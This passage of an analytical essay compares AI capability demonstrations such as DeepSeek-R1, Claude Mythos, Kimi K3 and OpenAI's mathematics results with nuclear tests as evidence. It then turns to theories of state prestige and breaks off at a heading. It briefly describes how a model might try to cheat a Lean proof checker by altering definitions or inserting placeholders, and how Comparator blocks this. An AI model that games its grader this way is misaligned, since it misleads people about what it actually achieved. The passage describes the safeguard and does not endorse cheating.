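Government papers from before the AlphaGo match in March 2016 would help to show whether the match changed Chinese policy or gave officials a good argument for what they already wanted. If ministries had already proposed a national plan with similar targets, the match could at most have brought the plan forward or enlarged it.

Budgets would show how much AlphaGo enlarged government AI plans. A researcher could compare AI spending after the match with the earlier trend, as Lee Dong-wook did for South Korea, and with spending on quantum communication and neuroscience, which were also megaprojects but unrelated to Go. If all three grew at the same rate, a general push for advanced technology would explain the increase. If AI spending began to grow faster than the other two in the spring of 2016, before the White House reports, the case that AlphaGo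 contributed would be much stronger.

Evidence that a senior official had refused to fund AI before the AlphaGo match and changed his mind because of it would be more conclusive than internal mentions of the match. A ministry that already wanted money could cite AlphaGo in private as easily as in public.

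## DeepSeek, Claude Mythos and other AI "Sputnik moments" since 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released the language model R1. Six days later the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that it was "AI's Sputnik moment". Kai-Fu Lee had earlier made a similar comparison about AlphaGo's effect on China. Commentators have since applied the phrase to other Chinese models.

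### What outsiders could check about DeepSeek-R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. An earlier version, trained mainly by trial and error, reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fixed this by first training the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternating between rewarding good answers and training on selected examples. The company reported that R1 matched or beat o1, a leading model from the American company OpenAI, on several benchmarks.

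Outsiders could check this because DeepSeek published R1's weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training, under a licence that lets anyone use or alter them. Anyone with powerful enough computers could test R1 on questions its makers had never seen. The weights were therefore an index of what the model could do, though high scores did not guarantee that it was as good at everyday work. In Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*, Alice Han cites evidence that R1 did worse in private tests on practical tasks than its benchmark results suggested.

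R1's cost could not be determined from its weights. Fortune (2025) reported DeepSeek's claim that the model took two months and under $6 million to build, 3 to 5 per cent of o1's reported cost. The World Economic Forum's *Why China’s AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise* likewise gives $5.6 million as the cost of R1. But that figure comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, the model from which it built R1. It covers 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and excludes earlier research and experiments.

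Outsiders could at least test whether the claim was plausible. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters, or weights, for each token, so training would have taken about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported, each chip would have averaged about 330 trillion operations a second, a third of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Engineers can achieve that, so the claim is believable. But the published model confirms only the 37 billion figure. Outsiders could not verify the number of tokens, the hours, or what DeepSeek had spent on failed attempts.

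### The market fall and the comparison with Sputnik

On Monday 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 17 per cent of its value. MoneyWeek's *China's DeepSeek AI is a 'Sputnik moment' for the US* puts the loss at $593 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered on Wall Street. The shares regained almost 9 per cent on Tuesday. Investors feared that if good models were cheap to train, AI companies would need fewer chips. Others concluded that they would need more. Han cites the economist William Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal.

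DeepSeek had published its cost figure a month before the fall. Between then and late January, R1 showed how good a model DeepSeek could build on V3, and DeepSeek's free app overtook ChatGPT in downloads on Apple's App Store. The timing suggests that investors were reacting to R1's performance and the sudden attention as much as to any news about costs.

According to Fortune (2025), President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American technology companies and said they should be "laser-focused on competing". Han thought the Sputnik label was misleading, partly because DeepSeek's R1 did not seem as capable as the best American models. She suggested that historians may see AlphaGo as the real Sputnik moment and companies like DeepSeek as one result of it.

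According to the World Economic Forum article, nobody should have been surprised by R1, because China had made AI a national priority in 2017 and was filing four times as many AI patents as the United States by 2022. But this does little to distinguish R1 from Sputnik, which American intelligence agencies had also predicted. More importantly, the Soviet Union did something no country had done before, while DeepSeek roughly matched a product that OpenAI was already selling. DeepSeek also made its model available to its rivals, whereas the Soviet Union kept the R-7's design secret. Both events showed many Americans that they had overestimated their country's lead.

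### What Washington did next

Several measures that could pass for a response to DeepSeek came before the market fall.

| Date | American measure | Connection with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 and October 2023 | Controls on selling advanced AI chips to China, extended in 2023 to the H800 | None, as they came before R1 |
| 20–23 January 2025 | Trump revokes Joe Biden's order on AI safety, announces the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project and orders an AI action plan | R1 was only days old |
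| 31 January 2025 | Texas bans DeepSeek from state-owned devices | Names DeepSeek |
| February 2025 | Members of Congress propose a similar ban for federal devices | Names DeepSeek |
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip | Officials had considered it under Biden |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan and agrees to let H20 sales resume | Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January |

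The measures that clearly responded to DeepSeek were narrow limits on who could use its products. The Action Plan was much broader, covering data centres, regulation and exports. R1 may well have influenced two of its recommendations, which were to encourage American companies to publish open-weight models and to have the Commerce Department evaluate Chinese ones. But the administration had decided to write a plan before the alarm over DeepSeek began.

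Both sides of the export-control debate used DeepSeek to support their case. According to the World Economic Forum article, the controls pushed Chinese engineers to do more with fewer chips. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that R1 made the controls more important. In April, a House committee cited DeepSeek in a call for tighter restrictions. If DeepSeek did lead Washington to tighten its controls, the effect was brief. The administration's H20 restriction lasted about three months, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200.

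### What Anthropic claimed for Claude Mythos Preview

DeepSeek let everyone test R1, but on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws unknown to a program's makers. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the model was better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human researchers.

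Anthropic gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. In the announcement that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said similar capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. It wanted defenders to repair their software first.

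Restricting access also made the claims harder to check. Anthropic could not publish details of unrepaired flaws without helping attackers, so it faced the dilemma that Green and Long describe for secret weapons. In Romania, Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil* reports that a spokesman for the Dutch cybersecurity agency said the flaws' real impact was hard to verify without technical details. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make the model sound formidable, because it planned to charge partners for further use.

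The best public evidence came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that Anthropic had allowed to test the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

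The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had gained access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

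In May a newer version finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). On its own, this improvement over the April version could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would have at least six of those successes about 18 per cent of the time. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, which the April version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

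The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster trend.

### How Western governments and banks reacted

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, without waiting for independent results, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to warn them about Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) calls the meeting urgent but adds that many of the executives were already in Washington. Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank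 CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

Officials could sensibly have issued a warning even if they doubted Anthropic's claims, because a warning committed them to little. Their interest in using the model is better evidence that they took it seriously. The White House was reportedly seeking access for government agencies, although the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*).

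The British institute published its results within six days of the announcement, and the government wrote to business leaders about the risk two days later. Elsewhere in Europe, most agencies had little or no access to the model. Germany's cybersecurity agency had talked to Anthropic but had not tested it. The agency's head, Claudia Plattner, said that whether such tools would reach the open market had deep implications for national and European sovereignty.

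This concern grew on 12 June, when the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5, a publicly available model based on Mythos with added safeguards. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026). Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, says it also covered a newer Mythos model. She wants Europe to raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 5 to 20 per cent within five years, and countries that each control part of the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, to bargain together for access.

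### Chinese views of Mythos

Anthropic did not offer its models in China, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, had long supported export controls against the country. This gave Chinese commentators reason to distrust the company, but ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* found that few loudly doubted its claims. Many Chinese programmers already used Anthropic's coding tool, so they could judge the company by its earlier products as well as its announcements.

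Chinese officials became more worried over the summer. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* cites unnamed people saying that officials saw Mythos as a possible weapon and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. They were preparing possible sanctions against American AI companies, to use only if Washington acted first. In September, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

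Chen's article shows that the state wanted Chinese organizations to take the threat seriously. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous his ministry thought Mythos was, because a security ministry gains influence when people feel threatened. Chen also put political rumours made with AI first among the risks he listed.

### Kimi K3 and the uses of the phrase

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and ten days later published its weights. The model took first place in a ranking of AI systems by how well they code website interfaces. But Moonshot said K3 was behind the best American models overall, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026).

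American officials accused Chinese companies of distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. China called the charge groundless. The published weights show how well K3 performs but not how Moonshot achieved it, just as DeepSeek's weights did not show its costs. If Moonshot relied heavily on American models to train K3, its performance is weaker evidence that the company could match them independently.

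People drew different lessons from the release. Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed obstacles to new data centres, state regulations and proposals for the government to approve models in advance. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke called it a Sputnik moment for open models, arguing in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI* that such models are becoming essential to AI leadership and that the United States is falling behind. In another version of the column, *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), she warns that banning Chinese models would put American researchers at a disadvantage.

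Two weeks before K3 appeared, *Will Trump's AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?* (Siskind, 2026) had already described a Chinese AI model as today's equivalent of Sputnik. People who favor opposing policies can all use the comparison, because it implies that the United States must act without specifying how.

Others reject the Sputnik comparison or prefer a different precedent. The tech analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response to K3 an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one over DeepSeek, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese AI Model Takes U.S. by Surprise* (2026). A Foreign Policy article summarized by Minval Politika in October 2026 compared American fears about Chinese AI to the missile gap. It argued that Washington was watching the most advanced models while Beijing concentrated on spreading AI through its economy.

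Chinese state media object to the Cold War associations of the term "Sputnik moment". People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) prefers "DeepSeek moment" and presents Chinese AI as a contribution to all humanity. The article also criticizes American chip controls, and describing Chinese AI this way helps China argue against them.

### The audiences that reacted

DeepSeek's free app and permissive licence suggest that it wanted to attract users and developers, but investors and politicians in the United States reacted most strongly. The Chinese government also took an interest. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out, and Chinese policymakers later became more supportive of open models as a way to depend less on American platforms.

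Anthropic aimed its announcement of Claude Mythos mainly at people who could repair software, and it had briefed American officials. European and Chinese officials reacted partly to the model's capabilities and partly to being left out. A public release would have resolved the complaint about being left out, but it would also have given attackers the model.

Moonshot may have intended K3's release as a signal to its own government. According to an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, it was probably no coincidence that K3 appeared shortly before President Xi Jinping opened China's main AI conference. Moonshot did not need to impress the US Treasury, whose threat of sanctions could only make its business harder.

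## How much an AI demonstration proves, compared with a nuclear test

Officials and investors had to judge DeepSeek, Mythos and Kimi K3 from benchmark scores, company statements and a few outside tests. A nuclear test gives rival governments evidence that is much harder to manipulate. No country can set off a nuclear explosion without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the shock reaches seismometers abroad whether or not the country wants it to.

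### Faking a result and hiding a failure

Training a leading AI model is also difficult and expensive. But the public usually sees only text, a score or a video, and people can produce all of these without the model. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its new model, Gemini, seemed to chat aloud with a person who was drawing a duck. Google had given the model still images and typed prompts. The model was real and a Google blog post showed the prompts, so the company had exaggerated an ability rather than invented one, but viewers could not have known that from the video.

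A written claim is even easier to make than a demonstration. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found the answers in existing papers. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake, and Weil's post disappeared.

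Outsiders also cannot detect what an AI company keeps to itself, including a model's failed attempts. Nuclear tests are harder to hide. American aircraft picked up dust from the secret Soviet test of 1949, and seismometers recorded North Korea's disappointing first explosion. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The Soviet Union did the same in 1957, when it announced Sputnik but not the crashes of earlier R-7 rockets.

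### Deciding what counts as success

It is usually fairly clear whether a nuclear test succeeded, because a chain reaction either released a great deal of energy or did not. Specialists may still argue about the design, as they do about India's hydrogen bomb.

People start arguing about what an AI demonstration proves sooner than they do with a nuclear test, because they want to know how capable the model is in general and every test covers only part of that. In September 2026, *AI in math*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first in its overall index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164.

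Mathematics competitions have clearer rules, but it still matters who marks the proofs. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which fewer than 9 per cent of human contestants do. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, reports that the organizers had asked AI companies to wait another week. Former medallists had marked OpenAI's proofs for the company, while the olympiad's own markers graded Google DeepMind's. Members of OpenAI's team told Scientific American that the tasks expected of a more general AI would be harder to judge as right or wrong.

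### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, and the benchmark measures both whether a player finishes and how few actions it needs.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent for the new model. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software surrounding the model. A language model does not automatically retain its reasoning from one move to the next, so the harness has to send it back. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI, Astra kept its hidden reasoning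 between moves, and the software compressed the history when it grew too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The lower headline figure measures how well Astra plays when it has to decide what to write down, under the same conditions as its rivals. The higher one measures how well it plays with the memory OpenAI provides. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence, able to learn any skill as efficiently as a human, should succeed in the Standard harness. There is also a reasonable case for the other harness, because the people who set the human baseline could remember their own thoughts. ARC Prize did not claim that either score made Astra a general intelligence.

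OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9 per cent figure to claim that the model had reached the top of the benchmark. Many reports then compared that figure with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the outlet's own coverage, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI knew how much the harness mattered, because it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that July.

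Seismic estimates also depend on assumptions, which is why Terry Wallace and Indian scientists disagreed so widely about the combined yield of the devices India exploded on 11 May 1998. They were estimating the same quantity, so at most one of them could be right, whereas both of Astra's scores are right because each describes a different combination of model and software. A government can muffle an explosion by setting it off in sand, but other countries measure it with their own seismometers.

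### Tests that go wrong or wear out

Benchmark scores can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, was for some time a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark had lost its value. Leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which could make their scores too high. The auditors also checked 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole set.

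Companies also have a reason to prepare for whatever test the public watches. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) examines how a signal loses its meaning once senders know what rewards depend on it. The paper is about signals of good conduct, but benchmarks have the same problem. If a company trains its model on tasks that closely resemble the test, the score may rise without much improvement in other work.

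Benchmarks become less informative over time, because answers get into training data and because a test no longer shows which model is best once several score near 100 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 is already the third in its series, and ARC Prize is considering what should follow it. India's 1974 explosion, by contrast, is still proof that India could build a nuclear device. Astra's September scores will also remain true, but they will become less useful for comparing it with other models.

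### What imitators learn

In 1945 James Franck and his colleagues worried that a demonstration would show other governments that the bomb worked. Those governments would still have needed years to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas an AI company's rivals may already have most of what they need to reproduce what it demonstrates.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten open mathematics problems. One result was a proof that nonsofic groups exist, which are algebraic objects mathematicians had long looked for. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes an observer who said that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved the same thing in their ordinary chat interfaces. If they did so without finding OpenAI's argument online, they had needed only someone to pick the right question. That would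 help imitators, but it would also make the original result weaker evidence that Astra could do something other models could not.

Publishing a model's weights helps imitators much more than a demonstration does, because it gives them the capability itself, which no nuclear test has done.

### Repeating an AI demonstration

One great advantage of AI demonstrations over nuclear tests is that other people can often repeat them. India cannot settle the argument about its 1998 hydrogen bomb without setting off another or releasing secret data. Anyone who doubts a released AI model can test it on a new problem that the company could not have prepared for. If the weights are public, as with DeepSeek-R1, researchers can also choose the harness themselves and be sure nobody has changed the model between tests.

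Unsolved problems make a stronger test, because there is no known answer for a model to have memorized. Their solutions are hard to check, so *FrontierMath Erdős*, the benchmark that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, requires proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Bloom chose 68 problems that were open in August 2026, preferring difficult ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal.

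A model could still try to cheat, for instance by changing a definition to make the problem trivial or using a placeholder for a missing step. A program called Comparator therefore checks that the submission proves exactly the statement Epoch set, without extra assumptions, and then replays the whole proof. Epoch has to trust Comparator, its isolated environment and the core of Lean. It also has to trust that each Lean statement means the same as the original problem. An AI system wrote 18 of the 68 statements, which Bloom then reviewed.

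Epoch gave five models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two and the others none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Across all of Epoch's attempts, Astra solved one of those problems six times out of six and the other four out of four, which suggests that the two successes weren't luck. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved three more.

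The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Including failures, Epoch spent over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. A company could make the work look far cheaper, without saying anything false, by reporting only its successful attempts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

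### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Lean proofs accompanied about 42 per cent of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

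Many of the remaining proofs had no such check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reported that the release's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was still unchecked and hard to follow.

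Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. That seems plausible, but OpenAI's confidence alone is not enough evidence. In February it submitted proofs for ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof, and experts rejected one proof it had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

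IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Even a model that solved only one in a hundred would have produced 40 successes. OpenAI released statistics on its attempts, but Sutherland wanted it to publish the unsolved problems too, so that others could see what the model could not do.

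### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

If the Lean statement is right and the checker works, a false theorem will not pass. But readers may still misunderstand what the computer has checked. In September OpenAI published a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

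OpenAI handled its next major result differently. In October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. In November five outside physicists confirmed that the proof's Lean code addressed the right problem and published about a million lines of it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* also reports that the 1,147-page written proof remained unpublished and that the physicists did not claim to understand it fully.

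The most thoroughly checked claim came from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. On 20 November he released a proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The next day the organization that develops Lean and the group behind its main mathematical library certified both the statement and the roughly 17-million-line proof. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no human yet fully understands the proof.

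Lean can show that a theorem is true but not who deserves credit for the proof. Alpöge chose a promising approach and says Claude then "far outpaced" him, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Outsiders cannot tell from the 17 million lines of code how much Claude would have achieved without him.

### Costly signals of what AI companies intend

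Even a perfect test of what a model can do does not show what its owner will do with it. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, examines how governments and companies can make their intentions in AI believable. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer if it fails to keep a promise or carry out a threat. This definition is narrower than Spence's idea and would not cover a nuclear test as evidence that a bomb works.

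CSET applies to AI the four mechanisms that Quek tested. Companies tie their hands when they publicly promise to have their models evaluated. Spending on test facilities is a sunk cost, while continuing checks on how data centres use their chips are an installment cost. Making models easier to interpret is a reducible cost, because the company may later recover some of the money.

The study's three cases are military AI, government commitments to "democratic AI", and companies' release of language models. In the third, it treats Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until a competitor had released something similar as a signal of restraint. Anthropic probably lost customers by waiting. But from outside, a company holding back a finished product looks much like one whose product isn't ready, so the signal depended on people believing that Claude already worked. CSET warns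 that companies and governments may view costs differently and that audiences can misread signals.

Tying hands could also make demonstrations of ability more convincing. A company could publish a list of problems before its model attempts them and promise to report every result, so that leaving out the failures would embarrass the company.

### The strongest and weakest AI demonstrations

Astra's two solutions in Epoch's benchmark run come closest to a nuclear test in how much they prove. An outsider chose the problems in advance, nobody helped the model, and a computer checked the proofs. The solutions are close to an index, though of a narrow ability. The Riemann proof is a far greater achievement, but it is weaker evidence of what an AI system can do alone. Published weights that anyone can test on new tasks are also strong evidence. Independent tests of closed models, such as ARC Prize's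 of Astra or the British institute's of Mythos, are good evidence too, if people quote the conditions along with the score.

Edited videos and unsupported announcements prove very little. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but did not say which. A company without any such solutions could have written the same sentence, and OpenAI had a lot to gain from being believed. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) notes that the company was planning a stock market listing and reportedly hoped for a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. Mathematicians outside OpenAI had no way to check the claim until the October manuscripts, which gave it substantial support, much as Sputnik had supported the Soviet missile announcement of August 1957.

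## Why governments stage demonstrations: security, domestic politics and prestige

OpenAI had investors to impress before a stock market listing. Governments' motives are harder to establish, because leaders usually describe a nuclear test as a response to a foreign threat, whatever else they hoped to gain from it. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, warned against accepting such explanations uncritically. He thought scholars too often started from a government's decision to build a bomb and worked backwards to a threat that "must" have caused it.

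### Sagan's three models

In the security model, a state that faces a nuclear-armed rival builds its own bomb or finds an ally that will protect it with one. The domestic politics model attributes a nuclear programme to people inside the country who benefit from it, such as scientists who want money and interesting work, or politicians who expect the bomb to be popular. A foreign threat helps them argue for the programme, but they would have wanted it anyway. In the norms model, governments acquire nuclear weapons for the same reason they acquire a national airline or an Olympic team, because they believe a modern state ought to have one.

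Sagan was explaining why states build nuclear weapons, not why they test them, but each model suggests when a test is likely.

| Model | A government should test when | It should hold back when |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A rival has gained a new capability and a test would help to deter it | An ally offers reliable protection, or a test would provoke a worse threat |
| Domestic politics | The laboratories have won over the leader, or the leader needs popularity | The programme's supporters lose power |
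| Norms | Other countries see testing as the mark of a great power | Other countries see testing as the mark of an outlaw |

A government can have more than one motive for a single test. When France exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Sahara in February 1960, President Charles de Gaulle said the country was "stronger and prouder".

### The argument over India in 1974

Sagan considers India the best case for the domestic politics model. If China's 1964 test had determined India's policy, India should have started a crash programme, and American intelligence thought India could have tested by 1967 or 1968. Instead, Indian officials argued for years over whether to build a bomb. Homi Bhabha claimed that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, but his figure left out the reactors and the plants for separating plutonium. His successor, Vikram Sarabhai, stopped the work on explosives. After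 Sarabhai died in 1971, the scientists who wanted a bomb began lobbying Indira Gandhi.

Nobody asked the armed forces how a nuclear weapon would affect their war plans. The defence minister reportedly learned of the test ten days in advance, and the foreign minister 48 hours. The test took place during a recession and a crackdown on striking railway workers. In a June poll, 90 per cent of those who had heard of the explosion said they were personally proud of it, and support for Gandhi rose by a third in a month. She denied domestic motives but acknowledged that the test "would have been useful for elections".

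Defenders of the security model can answer much of this. Gandhi approved the device before her popularity collapsed and after two new threats had emerged: Pakistan's decision to seek a bomb, and the American aircraft carrier that entered the Bay of Bengal during the war of December 1971. Keeping the plan from ministers also made it harder for foreign governments to find out and intervene.

The security model is worse at explaining why India did not follow the test with a systematic weapons programme. Sagan concedes that there is no firm evidence of Gandhi's reasons, because she asked no questions at the decisive meetings in early 1974 and never explained her approval. Fear of China and Pakistan probably explains why India wanted to be able to make a bomb, but the explosion itself did more for Gandhi's popularity and India's status than for the country's security.

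### Why prestige needs a clear line

Status of this kind depends on what governments think other governments believe. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines*, the political scientist Barry O'Neill distinguishes prestige from reputation. A country has a reputation for a quality if other countries believe it has that quality. It has prestige if each of them also believes that the others believe this.

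Governments' beliefs about each other's views matter when they want to join the side that most others are joining, a situation that *Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige* (O'Neill 2006) singles out. Suppose a neutral government gains 4 by siding with a great power if most other neutrals do the same, and loses 6 if they don't. It should join only if it thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that they will. If every neutral government privately admires the great power but sees only a 50 per cent chance that the others will join, they all stay out. A spectacular success that everyone watches, and knows everyone else is watching, could raise that figure to 90 per cent. The neutrals would then join, even though none of them thinks any better of the great power than before.

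O'Neill argues that an achievement best confers prestige when success is clearly distinct from failure. An aircraft either breaks the sound barrier or doesn't, and a bomb is either nuclear or not. Literacy and democracy improve by degrees, so a government that admires another country's schools can't be sure others have noticed or drawn the same conclusion. This argument would help explain why India gained recognition as a nuclear power while experts still disagreed about the size of its explosions.

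To support the theory, O'Neill searched historical studies for achievements that had brought countries prestige. He found aircraft carriers, supersonic airliners, colonies and the first ascent of Everest, most of which have a clear line. But because the search started from successes, a fairer test would also count clear achievements that impressed nobody and gradual ones, such as a country's growing wealth, that impressed many people.

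The theory also implies that sanctions meant to discourage a test may make it more attractive. O'Neill warns that pressure on North Korea and Iran increases the prestige they can win by defying it.

### Do humiliated states pay more?

Barnhart (2013), in *Prestige, Humiliation and International Politics*, uses a similar definition of prestige and asks which states are most willing to spend money on it. She argues that a public humiliation, such as a surprising defeat or a loss of territory, makes other governments reconsider how much attention a state deserves. The state then spends heavily to show that it still has the qualities they respected. A dominant power will match the spending if the humiliated state is close enough to overtake it.

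In her statistical chapter, which covers conquest, Barnhart reports that recently humiliated states were more likely to make sacrifices for prestige. One of her historical cases is the Scramble for Africa in the late nineteenth century, when European powers took over 95 per cent of the continent, including land they knew would cost more than it was worth. The other is the nuclear build-up of the late 1960s. In her account, Soviet leaders wanted to match American prestige, and American leaders responded because they thought others would judge them by the size of their arsenal.

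Barren colonies are good evidence for her argument because neither security nor profit explains them well. The arsenals are more ambiguous, because a defeat can make a country feel unsafe as well as embarrassed, and some strategists believed that extra warheads would matter in a war. A Moon landing had almost no military use, so it is a better test.

### Apollo

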